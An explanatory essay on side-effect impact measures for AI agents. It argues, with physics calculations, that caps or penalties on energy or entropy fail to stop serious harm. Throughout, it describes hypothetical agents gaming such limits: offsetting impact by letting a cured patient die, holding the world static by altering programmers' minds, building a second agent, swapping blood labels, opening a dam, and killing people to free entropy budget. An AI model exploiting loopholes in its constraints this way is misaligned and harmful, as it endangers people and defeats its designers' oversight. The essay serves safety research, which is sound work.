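# Side-effect constraints on AI agents, and why a limit on entropy or energy does not prevent serious harm

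## What is a side effect, and how could an agent be made to avoid one?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing actions, such as turning a robot's wheels or deleting files on a server. A side effect is a change the agent makes to the world that its task does not require. AI safety researchers have looked for a general rule that would keep such changes small without anyone having to foresee each one. Some candidate rules would protect objects, or the options that remain open after the agent has finished. Others would limit a physical quantity, such as the energy the agent uses or the entropy it creates.

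*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to popularize the term "side effect" and made "avoiding negative side effects" one of its five practical research problems. Its example is a robot that earns a reward for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. Because the reward depends only on the box, a robot that is working correctly loses no reward by breaking the vase, and it will probably take the straight line if that is even slightly quicker.

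A second stock example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a 2016 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the broom as an agent with a utility function, a score it tries to maximize. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The person who gave the order would also deduct points for a flood, and many more for a death, but the broom's score includes neither. It also gives the broom no reason to stop. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and one more bucket would make it 99.99% sure. That bucket adds 0.0009 points to its expected score, and nothing in the score counts against pouring it, so the broom pours it.

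Real machines cause side effects too. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

Definitions vary a little. That paper counts only undesired effects as negative side effects. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact "unnecessary for achieving its objective", a definition that applies whether or not anyone minds the impact. Amodei and colleagues concede that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. They still expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, and a disturbance is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it.

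### Why not list the forbidden effects?

A designer can deduct points if the robot breaks the vase, but it might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the list of possible harms could go on indefinitely. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes the same problem in software. Its agent, told to bring disk use below 90%, succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files. The paper proposes a command called "dont-disturb", which names a condition that the agent must never violate, even under a direct order. This protects the files only if someone thought to include them in such a condition.

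The alternative is to limit effects in general. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates this with a task from Yudkowsky, which is to put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate "and do nothing else". The hard part for safety is defining "nothing else". If someone could define it once, the same definition would work for tasks involving strawberries or cauldrons, and the designer would not first have to write down everything that people value. Krakovna calls this "minimalistic value alignment", meaning that the agent may not do quite what people want, but it at least avoids disasters such as turning the planet into paperclips.

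Researchers disagree about how much the definition of a side effect must depend on human preferences. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, an article for the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, hopes that it can depend on them very little. Impact on everything people care about is complicated, but a much simpler quantity, roughly "impact on everything", might always exceed it, so that limiting the simpler quantity would limit both. He imagines aliens with quite different minds solving the same problem and arriving at a measure that humans would also consider safe.

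Krakovna thinks that a measure free of human values probably cannot also be useful. She cites an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill matters only if the water was special in some way, and nothing about the splash shows whether it was. Krakovna is not very fond of this small example, but it is hard to answer. She still sees a use for a measure that includes some information about preferences, since people could at least read and check a separate term for "low impact".

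Companies that deploy agents now use the term in plain-language instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, directs them to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones", and its examples include spending money, sending emails and deleting a user's files. This leaves the model to judge how large a side effect is, whereas the research proposals try to measure it numerically.

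### Penalties and caps

Most of those proposals use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical scores. A *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is intact. At each step the agent takes an *action* and the world moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a step. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts as 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, after any discounting.

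To this, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state with which the actual state is compared. It might be the agent's starting state, or the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the *null action*, which stands for doing nothing. The choice of baseline matters a good deal. The deviation measure, d, measures how far the actual state is from the baseline. The weight β (beta) sets how many points of reward the agent loses for each unit of deviation. A rule like this, which assigns a number to the agent's effect, is called an *impact measure*.

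Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. The formula can protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose that walking round the vase loses the robot 1 point, that making an omelette earns the cook 20, and that breaking the vase or the eggs is a deviation of 1. If β is 5, breaking either one carries a penalty of 5, so the robot walks round the vase to avoid losing more than 1 point, and the cook breaks the eggs because the omelette earns more than the penalty takes away. The robot would break the vase if β were below 1, and the cook would not make the omelette if β were above 20.

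A hard cap below 1 saves the vase but also forbids the omelette, however much anyone wants it, which is why Krakovna and colleagues find constraints too inflexible for a general rule. A cap of 1 allows the omelette, but it also lets the robot walk straight through the vase, because a cap does not discourage changes within the limit. The penalty forbids nothing outright, so the robot would still break the vase if haste were worth 6 points instead of 1. Amodei and colleagues mention both forms, a preference for small effects and a limited "budget" of impact. Weld and Etzioni also used both. Their "dont-disturb" command overrides the agent's goal, while under "restore" the agent tidies up afterwards unless its goal requires a mess.

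If the task has a maximum value, a penalty on impact works almost like a cap on impact. In the talk, Yudkowsky changes the broom's score to 1 − Impact when the cauldron is full and 0 − Impact when it is empty. Filling the cauldron can add at most 1 to the score, so any plan whose impact exceeds that of standing idle by more than 1 scores worse than standing idle. The extra bucket adds only 0.0009 to the expected score before the penalty, so even a small splash now outweighs its benefit.

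The penalty weight β is still hard to choose in practice. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments in which language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. An explicit penalty cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts as the agent runs and comes with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur, which makes the penalty somewhat more like a cap. A cap seems better suited to serious harm, since no reward should justify a catastrophe. But a cap, like a penalty, only helps if the measure assigns the catastrophe a high value.

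### How an impact measure fails

According to Yudkowsky's article, a safe impact measure must never score an action that destroys a great deal of value as low impact, and it must not raise so many false alarms that every plan scores as high impact.

*Empowerment*, a quantity from information theory, measures how much an agent's choice of actions determines what happens next. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising empowerment, but point out that the penalty could be small for a serious harm and large for a trivial effect. An agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses can either press it or not press it, so the button counts for one bit at most. An agent whose every move somebody writes down in a notebook has maximum empowerment, even though it has affected only the notebook.

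Measuring changes to large objects instead of bits does not obviously help. Naiff and Goel retell an argument in which an AI calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would move far less mass, so it would count as trivial by comparison under a measure of displaced mass.

The false-alarm failure appears most clearly in measures that count everything the agent touches. A one-gram weight on Earth pulls on the Moon and accelerates it by roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. The effect is absurdly small, but it is an effect, and the same goes for every other particle within reach of gravity. A measure that counts affected particles therefore gives every action the same enormous score. The consequence is worse than a wasted measure. When every option carries an identical penalty,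 the penalty drops out of the comparison, and the agent chooses exactly as it would with no penalty at all. (Under a hard cap, the same measure would forbid either everything or nothing.)

Measuring how far the particles move, instead of counting them, is difficult because weather is chaotic. If any disturbance of the air leads to entirely different weather a year later, then any action that disturbs the air changes where all the molecules in the atmosphere end up, and deliberately rearranging them adds little to an agent's score. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this problem with Krakovna by contrasting a butterfly whose wingbeat changes next year's weather with an agent that steers a hurricane into a city. People see an obvious difference between the two, but the total distance the particles move may be about the same.

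Tests on a weak agent might not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky's talk describes an agent whose model of the world contains only a few causal links, so most of its actions seem to disturb very little and the penalty works as intended. Once the agent learns about gravity, every action receives much the same penalty, even though the formula hasn't changed.

For this reason Yudkowsky proposes a deliberately extreme check, the Omni Test, in which the agent suddenly gains perfect control over every particle in the universe. An impact measure fails if the agent could then exert what people would regard as a large influence on the future while still scoring as low impact. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, extends the test from impact measures to whole AI designs, and compares a failure to a bug that would make a rocket explode if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the bug even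 if the planets were not due to line up for a century.

A fair objection is that no agent will ever control every particle, and that a measure with a loophole may work perfectly well for a household robot. Yudkowsky accepts precautions that rely on the agent's limits, but only as a backup. On his behalf, I think the better reason for the test is the effect a penalty has on an agent's search.

An agent penalized for each unit of measured impact benefits from finding plans whose impact the measure does not count, and a more capable agent can find more of them. The test is whether any such plans exist.

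### Energy, entropy and "low-entropy" policies

Physics offers quantities that look like ready-made impact measures, with agreed units and no reference to human values.

*Energy* is what it takes to move, lift or heat things. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule, the unit of energy. No process creates or destroys energy, so an agent that "uses" it converts it from a form that can still do work, such as the charge in a battery, into one that mostly cannot, such as slightly warmer air. *Free energy* is the most energy available for work at a constant temperature. Teaching notes from the University of Maryland define it as F = E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy.

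*Entropy* is, at bottom, a count. Air in a room has a certain temperature and pressure, and a vast number of different arrangements of its molecules would produce the same readings. Each such arrangement, with a definite location and energy for every molecule, is a microstate. The textbook publisher OpenStax gives Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for the entropy:

S = k ln W

Here W is the number of microstates, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (a kelvin is a degree of temperature counted from absolute zero). If a gas spreads into twice the space, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so with N molecules W grows by a factor of 2ᴺ. The logarithm turns that huge factor into a modest entropy increase of N × k × ln 2. It also makes entropies add, because the counts for two systems multiply when the systems are combined, as HyperPhysics'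 *Entropy as a Measure of the Multiplicity of a System* explains, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The formula depends on how many arrangements there are, not on which of them people would prefer.

*Entropy production* is the entropy that a process creates, often stated per second. Heat that flows into surroundings at a steady temperature raises their entropy by the amount of heat divided by the temperature. A computer that draws 300 watts in a room at 300 kelvin (27 °C) releases 300 joules of heat every second, and so produces about 1 joule per kelvin of entropy per second. Any real process increases total entropy. A refrigerator, for example, lowers the entropy of the food inside it but raises that of the kitchen by more.

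In reinforcement learning, "entropy" measures how random a policy is. An agent that always takes the same action has a policy entropy of zero, and one that chooses between two doors by flipping a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. The mathematics is closely related to Boltzmann's, but policy entropy describes the agent's choices, not the heat or matter around it. A robot that always presses a demolition button has zero policy entropy, even though the falling building produces a great deal of physical entropy. In reinforcement learning, a "low-entropy policy" is one whose choices are nearly predictable. From here on, *low-entropy policy* instead means a course of action that creates little physical entropy, however predictable or random the agent's choices are.

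## Why would anyone limit an agent's energy or entropy?

Energy and entropy look most attractive when compared with the simpler measures they might replace. Counting affected particles fails because every action affects every particle, as Yudkowsky's example of the one-gram weight showed. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that even reaching a decision moves electrons in the agent's transistors, and those electrons pull on everything else.

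The obvious repair is to measure how far the particles move. MIRI's slides for Yudkowsky's 2016 talk give the formula:

Impact(a) = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ(a) − xᵢ(∅)‖

Here a is the action being considered, ∅ is the null action, and xᵢ is where particle i ends up. The double bars give the distance between the two positions, and Σ adds up the distances for all particles. A kilogram of almost anything contains about 6 × 10²⁶ protons and neutrons, so the score is roughly proportional to mass times distance and can be measured in kilogram-metres. A robot that pushes a 10 kg box 5 metres scores 50. If it also smashes a 1 kg vase and the pieces land about a metre from where the vase stood, the score rises by about 1.

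So the formula is already a poor guide to what matters, and Yudkowsky lists three further problems with it: offsets, stasis and chaos.

Suppose an agent must cure a patient's cancer while keeping the sum small. The cured patient would move around, displace air and eat food for years, whereas after the null action the patient would be dead. The agent can therefore lower the sum by making sure that the patient still dies, which is called an *offset*. Arbital describes a worldwide version, in which the agent cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths steady.

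*Stasis* results when the same incentive applies to everything else. The penalty is lowest when the world looks as though the agent had never acted. An agent might therefore alter its programmers' minds so that they behave as they would have without it, or spread across galaxies to hold every atom near its expected place.

*Chaos*, the problem in the butterfly and hurricane example, distorts the score even in a single room. An ordinary room holds about 60 kg of air. If the robot stirs it, the average molecule ends up, once the draughts have mixed the air, more than two metres from where it would otherwise have been. That adds about 145 kilogram-metres, nearly three times the score for the box. The penalty is about the same wherever in the room the molecules end up. Arbital discusses counting only the changes an agent can foresee, but then an agent could release poison without penalty as long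 as it did not know whom the poison would hurt.

A limit on entropy handles the stirred air case much better. Stirring leaves the temperature and pressure about the same, so the number of possible arrangements, and therefore the entropy, hardly changes. A limit on energy would also make it impossible to hold galaxies in place. Neither limit obviously prevents offsetting, since killing a patient takes very little energy, but dealing with two of the three problems is a fair reason to consider these limits further.

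### 100 kilowatt-hours per question

An early version of the idea concerned an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, asked members of the forum LessWrong which questions would be safe to ask it. In the resulting thread, *safe questions to ask an oracle*, one participant was more worried that the oracle might turn the planet and everyone on it into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, to work out an answer.

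Even asking an oracle "What is 1 + 1?" might not be safe. Another participant imagined an oracle that uses every resource it can get to check whether the basic axioms of arithmetic contradict each other, in case the answer is not 2. Someone replied that nobody would want to build such a machine, and that a reasonable oracle would stop once it had probably come within 2 or 3% of the best solution. But that assumes the oracle has a sensible stopping rule. Others wanted an explicit limit on resources, and one suggested writing the question so that it asks for an answer using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy, "gross, total". The same person could not think of a really dangerous attack that this limit would allow, but expected to have missed some.

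100 kilowatt-hours (360 million joules) is a modest amount of energy, enough to run a 300-watt computer for two weeks. Do the Math's *My Neighbors Use Too Much Energy* puts American energy use in 2010, including losses in power plants and engines, at about 240 kilowatt-hours per person per day, so the oracle would get what one American used in ten hours. That energy would melt roughly a quarter of a tonne of rock. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so an oracle that must melt or otherwise process most of the planet to build its computer will run out of energy almost immediately.

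A limit like this also has a practical advantage that the particle formula lacks. If the oracle draws all its power through one cable, an electricity meter can record how much it uses and a switch can cut it off, so nobody has to ask the oracle for an estimate. This partly answers a participant's worry about an infinite regress, in which the oracle uses resources to check that it has not used too many, then uses more to check that check.

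The word "consuming" causes more trouble. Another participant objected that energy cannot be created or destroyed and tends to spread out in every direction, so someone has to draw a boundary around what counts as consumed. The person who proposed the limit then wondered whether entropy might work better.

On this point it does. What a battery loses as it runs down is free energy, and at a steady surrounding temperature

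free energy lost = temperature × entropy produced

Unlike energy, entropy increases, so the amount an agent produces is a definite quantity. If the oracle turns its whole allowance into heat at 300 kelvin, it produces 1.2 million joules per kelvin of entropy. In that setting, a cap on energy consumed is equivalent to a cap on entropy produced.

The objector still thought that any simple rule would either leave easy loopholes or hold the AI responsible for a large share of all the energy or entropy in its future light cone, the region of space and time that its actions can affect. Someone else warned that an AI could use 100 kilowatt-hours to reorganize a lot of the world, or to build a second agent to do the rest of the work.

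### Charging for the extra

A later suggestion came from a forum member who had watched Yudkowsky's talk and wondered whether a more physical penalty would escape the problems of the distance formula. In the notation of the previous section, the agent would receive

task reward − β × (extra energy consumed, or extra entropy created, because of what the agent did)

The thought behind it was that highly destructive actions typically use a lot of energy.

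This penalty covers much more than the electricity that goes through the oracle's meter. If an agent persuades a factory manager by email to run the machines all night, the extra electricity counts as energy consumed because of the agent, even though it goes through someone else's meter. So does the energy used by any second agent that the first one builds. In principle, the penalty closes the most obvious loophole in the 100-kilowatt-hour limit.

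No meter can measure how much energy use is extra, so somebody, or the agent itself, has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If the agent cures a cancer patient who then lives another twenty years, the patient accounts for about 1.75 million kilowatt-hours at the American rate of 10 kilowatts per person. A penalty that includes all of that energy counts the cure as a large side effect and gives the agent a reason to prefer that the patient die.

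One reply pointed out that an agent with this penalty might also rush to turn off the stars, because this would prevent an enormous amount of entropy production. A designer can fix that particular fault by giving no credit for reductions, so that the penalty never falls below zero.

### Fowler's margin

The most developed of the three proposals is Stephen Fowler's, in a short post called *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*. Its starting point is Yudkowsky's task of the two identical strawberries. Fowler would add a condition to the task:

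|σ(agent acts) − σ(agent does nothing)| ≤ δ

Here σ (sigma) is the predicted entropy production per second in the region around the agent, and δ (delta) is the permitted margin. Suppose the strawberry laboratory's lights and equipment draw 3,000 watts at 300 kelvin, and so produce 10 joules per kelvin of entropy each second. With a margin of 2, the agent may choose only plans that keep σ between 8 and 12, which leaves it about 600 watts for its own work.

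The condition applies to a local region, so the agent does not have to account for its entire future light cone. It limits decreases in entropy production as well as increases, so putting out a star in the region would violate it, as would setting off a bomb. But some legitimate tasks greatly reduce entropy production, such as shutting down a nuclear power plant, one of Arbital's examples. A large plant may release 2 gigawatts of waste heat, or nearly 7 million joules per kelvin of entropy per second, and an agent with the strawberry margin could not switch it off. The designer would have to set δ separately for each kind of task.

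A limit per second is also different from a limit on the total. Over a year, 600 watts comes to more than 5,000 kilowatt-hours, over fifty times the oracle's allowance. The margin rules out a sudden burst of activity, but over a long period an agent could still use a lot of energy without exceeding it, unless the designer also capped the total.

A commenter on Fowler's post thought chaos was the main difficulty for any measure that compares the world with what would have happened otherwise. Fowler replied that the agent need not calculate the alternative exactly, and that a reasonably accurate approximation of its entropy production would do. This is quite convincing for the laboratory, where one can estimate entropy production from the equipment's power rating without predicting where each molecule of air will be. The estimate would be rougher outdoors, where a storm might arrive. Fowler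 concedes that one can construct environments in which an agent with limited computing power gets the estimate arbitrarily wrong and behaves arbitrarily badly, but argues that the same is true of every proposal for safe AI.

### The case for a physical measure

Fowler calls the change in entropy production "potentially an objectively measurable quantity", and for heat and machinery that is mostly right. Two engineers who disagree about the value of a vase can still agree on how much heat a furnace gives off. They would need more than a thermometer, because a substance with many microscopic ways to store energy warms up less when it absorbs the same heat, as Do the Math's *Elusive Entropy* explains. But they can account for this difference with tables of heat capacities.

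A designer who sets a limit on entropy would have to specify which entropy they mean, because different disciplines use the word for similar but distinct things. This is partly why Quanta Magazine (2024) calls entropy "perhaps the most divisive concept in physics". Specifying the kind of entropy still seems much easier than specifying what people care about.

The measure also does not require a list of good and bad outcomes. One of Arbital's puzzles shows why that would be useful. In it, an agent must paint all cars pink. People will notice and some will gasp, which is fine. But the agent might use microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are pink and eventually consume some bystanders. The puzzle is how to tell these consequences apart without first labelling one acceptable and the other bad.

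An energy limit can allow small side effects and still stop runaway ones. A gasp uses almost no energy. Machines that copy themselves and double in number need about twice as much energy with each generation, so even a budget a thousand times what the first generation used would run out during the tenth. The limit stops the copying without any information about bystanders or why they matter.

Many of the disasters that researchers describe involve enormous construction projects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe an AI with the goal of making paperclips that takes control of the Earth's resources, starts mass production and launches missions to colonize other planets. An AI limited to a household's electricity supply could hardly do this. Their other examples support an energy limit less well, because the harm need not take much energy. A spam filter might shut down the internet, and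 an AI told to cure a woman's cancer might kill her.

Fowler conjectures that an agent can do economically useful work with an entropy budget well below the amount needed for an existential disaster, meaning one that kills everybody or permanently ruins humanity's future. If so, a designer could set δ between those two amounts without knowing exactly where the danger begins.

The 600 watts allowed in the laboratory seems to be enough for the strawberry task. Two strawberries weighing 40 grams together contain about 54,000 joules of food energy, and 600 watts would supply nearly a thousand times that in a day, which leaves plenty of room for inefficient equipment. By contrast, an agent that took over an energy supply as large as that of the United States in 2010, about 3 trillion watts, would produce entropy at around 10 billion joules per kelvin per second, or 5 billion times the laboratory's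 margin.

That gap is very wide, but it only separates strawberries from disasters that require heavy industry. The conjecture requires a gap between useful work and every existential disaster, including those that would use the least energy or produce the least entropy. Fowler offers no calculation for that, and says only that the margin would exclude "almost all" unexpected strategies that involve a lot of optimization.

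### Could an entropy limit also restrict the agent's thinking?

Fowler also proposes using entropy to limit how hard an agent can search for a plan. An agent that compares more candidate plans is more likely to find a strange one that satisfies the letter of its instructions. If each comparison produces some minimum amount of entropy, monitoring the agent's total entropy production gives an upper limit on how many comparisons it has made. Fowler suggests that this limit would hold whatever technology the agent ran on.

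Such a minimum usually comes from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit of information produces at least k ln 2 of entropy, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Suppose the agent must erase at least one bit for each plan it rejects. A 300-watt computer at 300 kelvin produces 1 joule per kelvin of entropy each second, so it can reject at most about 10²³ plans per second.

That limit is real but very loose. Fowler acknowledges that it lies many orders of magnitude above the efficiency of today's computers. If a chip uses about 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic step, 300 watts powers 3 × 10¹⁴ steps per second, and judging a plan takes many steps. An agent that designed better hardware could therefore search several hundred million times faster without exceeding the same entropy budget.

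Even the loose limit applies only if the agent has to erase information. In principle, a computer can avoid erasing its memory by reversing its steps to recover the starting state. *Negentropy Overrated?* argues that the total amount of computation someone can do depends mainly on the space and time available. Even an unlimited supply of *negentropy*, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum, would help only as much as a modest increase in space and time.

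For a known machine, a plain energy meter gives a much tighter limit. At 10⁻¹² joules per step, the oracle's 100 kilowatt-hours would allow about 4 × 10²⁰ steps, and the operators could set a lower energy limit if that seemed too many. The figure holds only while the oracle runs on that machine.

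## How can an agent do serious harm while energy and entropy hardly change?

The forum reply about turning off the stars made a second objection, which its writer considered the fatal one. There are many "policies that don't increase entropy much but totally rearrange the universe", so an agent that stays within the limit can still break things people care about. The reply gave no figures, but calculating them supports the objection, and in some cases the harm is even more out of proportion to the entropy change than the quotation suggests.

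### The same count, a different arrangement

Two situations with the same number of microscopic arrangements W have the same entropy under Boltzmann's formula, S = k ln W, no matter how much people prefer one to the other.

Suppose a hospital refrigerator holds two bags of donated blood, one of type A and one of type O, and a robot swaps their labels. The blood stays at the same temperature, and the refrigerator still contains the same paper and ink. Apart from a trace of heat from the robot's arm, the energy is unchanged, and so is the number of possible microscopic arrangements, W, which determines the entropy. But a patient with type O blood may now be given the mislabeled type A blood and die.

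A designer can't respond by setting the permitted change to zero, because every real process creates some entropy and the agent would be unable to move. So suppose the tolerance is 1 joule per kelvin, which a 300-watt computer creates in one second. Turning Boltzmann's formula round gives the factor by which W can grow:

W(after) / W(before) = e^(ΔS/k) = e^(1 / (1.38 × 10⁻²³)) ≈ e^(7 × 10²²)

That factor has about 3 × 10²² digits because k is so small. Do the Math points out that k has the units of entropy, so one can think of it as a step size, and 1 joule per kelvin is 7 × 10²² steps.

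Each bit of lost order adds k ln 2 of entropy, so the same tolerance of 1 joule per kelvin corresponds to about 10²³ bits, or 13 billion terabytes. To lose that much order, an agent would have to randomize every bit on 13 billion one-terabyte drives, more than one for each person alive. The drives' motors would add far more entropy, but they would add just as much if the agent were making backups.

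Entropy is related to damage. Disordered states vastly outnumber orderly ones, which according to Quanta Magazine explains both why glass shatters and why ice melts. But the amount of entropy created is a poor guide to how much people mind the result. In a room at 300 kelvin, a 1 kg vase that falls one metre releases about 10 joules, which creates roughly 0.03 joules per kelvin of entropy. A 250-gram tray of ice that melts there creates about 27 joules per kelvin, some 800 times as much.

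Useful work also creates entropy, often more than the corresponding damage. Quantum Frontiers' *How I learned to stop worrying and…no, I've always adored entropy* (2026) gives the example of desalinating water for a city. Concentrating the salt lowers the water's entropy, but the work raises the entropy of the surroundings by more. A modern plant uses about 3 kilowatt-hours for each cubic metre of fresh water. The physical minimum is roughly 1 kilowatt-hour, and the other 2 become heat. A vandal who then lets the fresh water run back into the sea wastes at most the remaining 1 kilowatt-hour. Producing the water therefore creates about twice as much entropy as throwing it away.

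### Shuffling a million books

A library makes it possible to separate the entropy of disorder from the entropy of doing the work. Suppose it has a million books, all in catalogue order, and a robot puts them back on the shelves at random. The number of possible orders is 1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 and so on down to 1. The amount of order lost is the base-2 logarithm of that number, and a standard approximation gives

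1,000,000 × (log₂ 1,000,000 − 1.44) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷ bits

Multiplying this by k ln 2 gives an entropy increase of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per kelvin. A 300-watt computer produces that much in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. Even this figure assumes that nobody knows the new order. If the robot shuffled the books by a rule it remembers, less information would be lost, but the readers would be no better off.

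Moving the books adds much more entropy than their disorder does. Lifting a 1 kg book by a metre takes 9.8 joules, so lifting all of them takes 9.8 million joules, or 2.7 kilowatt-hours. Once that energy has become heat, it adds about 33,000 joules per kelvin of entropy, which is 10²⁰ times the entropy of the disorder.

A very strict limit on total entropy increase, such as 1 joule per kelvin, would stop the robot after about thirty books. But it would also stop a librarian trying to put the books back, because the limit restricts all lifting, and sorting the books takes as much lifting as shuffling them.

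Every limit that people have suggested is far looser than that. The oracle's 100 kilowatt-hours would be enough for 36 complete shuffles, or three if the robot wasted 90% of its energy. Fowler's margin in the strawberry laboratory left the agent 600 watts. A robot that moved one book every ten seconds would finish in just under four months and would use about 1 watt on average for the lifting. Even if it wasted 99% of its energy, it would draw only about 100 watts.

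With better engineering, a robot could do the same damage using less net energy than it takes to lift the books. Its arm could recover some of the lifting energy while lowering each book, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes, and slower movement would lose less to friction.

A shuffled library is a nuisance, but people could eventually put it back in order. If the robot instead shuffled a store of tissue samples in which each tube's position was the only record of whose it was, it would destroy the collection, though the calculation would be much the same.

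### Switches, valves and messages

The library robot has to touch each book, but an agent can often do more damage with less work, because people have built devices to let a small effort control a large one.

Suppose a dam holds back a million cubic metres of water that would fall 50 metres on average. An agent opens the gates by running a 1,000-watt motor for a minute, which uses 60,000 joules. The falling water releases 490 billion joules, about 8 million times as much. If the motor takes its power from the agent's own cable, the electricity meter shows only the 60,000 joules.

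A cap on the agent's own energy consumption therefore would not prevent the flood. The proposed penalty on all extra energy consumed because of the agent would count the energy of the falling water, but only if whoever estimates the penalty foresees the flood. Fowler's condition would also count it if the valley lay within the chosen region.

But counting everything downstream creates a problem, which came up in the discussion of oracles. The person who suggested 100 kilowatt-hours said the word "total" was meant to limit how much of the world the oracle could reorganize. Someone replied that any action, however tiny, eventually influences the world by more than 100 kilowatt-hours, and that no clear boundary separates this from deliberate manipulation. This objection seems right. A car burns about 100 kilowatt-hours of petrol in 150 kilometres, so if somebody asks the oracle to recommend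 a beach and then drives there, a truthful answer could use up the entire allowance.

Harm to information is harder still for a physical limit to catch, since it need not release any stored energy. At temperature T, Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit comes to kT ln 2 of heat. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 300 kelvin the minimum for erasing it is

8 × 10¹² × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules

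That is roughly the energy needed to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by two millimetres.

Real devices use vastly more. A hard disk that draws 7 watts and writes 200 megabytes per second needs 5,000 seconds to overwrite a terabyte, and uses 35,000 joules. This is more than a trillion times Landauer's minimum, but it is still only a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour. The oracle's allowance would be enough to wipe about 10,000 such disks. If the data is encrypted, the agent can make all of it unreadable by erasing every copy of the key, which may be only 256 bits long. (Deployed agents have already deleted data that people needed, at similarly trivial cost in energy.)

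A penalty on energy and entropy may miss this kind of harm even if it counts all downstream effects. If an agent moves a decimal point in a prescription, the pharmacy still dispenses a small bottle of tablets and the patient still swallows them, so energy use hardly changes. If the wrong dose kills the patient, total energy consumption falls.

A person gives off about as much heat when believing a lie as when believing the truth, and an official uses about as much energy following forged instructions as following real ones. An agent could therefore gain control of an institution by deceiving its staff without noticeably changing the institution's energy use.

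### Would a stricter limit help?

Lowering the cap or raising β, the weight of the penalty, doesn't solve this problem, and the table shows why. The table assumes that all the energy ends up as heat at 300 kelvin.

| Event | Heat (joules) | Entropy created (joules per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the labels on two bags of blood | less than 1 | less than 0.004 |
| Dropping a 1 kg vase by one metre | 10 | 0.03 |
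| Overwriting a one-terabyte disk | 35,000 | 120 |
| One person's body heat for a day | 8.4 million | 28,000 |
| Shuffling a million books | 9.8 million | 33,000 |
| Heating 120 litres of bath water by 25 °C | 12.6 million | 42,000 |
| Driving 150 km | 360 million | 1.2 million |

Changing β multiplies every penalty by the same number, so the events stay in the same order. If β is large enough that the agent loses 1 point for wiping the disk, it loses 360 for running a bath. A cap low enough to prevent the wiping also prevents the bath, and any limit that lets the agent do anything at all still allows it to swap the labels.

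Energy and entropy therefore fail both of Yudkowsky's requirements for a safe measure. Tightening the limit to catch more of the destructive actions also produces more false alarms.

### Making room in the budget

An agent can also take actions that produce a lot of entropy without exceeding a limit on the net total, if it stops something else that was producing entropy. The forum reply called such reductions "entropy offsets" and noted that they are available because so many processes constantly create entropy.

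People are among those processes. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 8.4 million joules, an average of 97 watts. Quantum Frontiers traces this energy from a breakfast waffle to the muscles and the surrounding air, which receives much of it as body heat. At about 100 watts, a person produces a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second.

Suppose the agent in the strawberry laboratory is allowed to use 600 watts but has found a faster method that needs 1,200. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so if six people no longer heated the building, the agent could use the faster method and stay within the margin. It could ask them to go home or kill them, and the formula would give the same result in either case once the bodies had cooled.

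The formula gives the agent no reason to prefer harmless ways of saving power, such as turning off some lights. These would usually be easier, and an agent with no reason to harm anyone might well choose them, but they are limited because the whole laboratory draws only 3,000 watts. An agent that wants to use much more power than that has to shut off something much bigger. If the region is large enough to include a million houses drawing about 1,200 watts each, cutting their power lets the agent use 1.2 billion watts without raising the total.

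A limit on net entropy production is worse in one respect than the particle formula it was supposed to improve on, because a decrease anywhere in the region offsets an increase anywhere else, however unrelated the two may be. The particle formula adds up distances, which are never negative, so a change in one place can't offset a change in another. Killing the cured cancer patient cancels the effects of the cure, but it can't cancel the movement of a box in another city.

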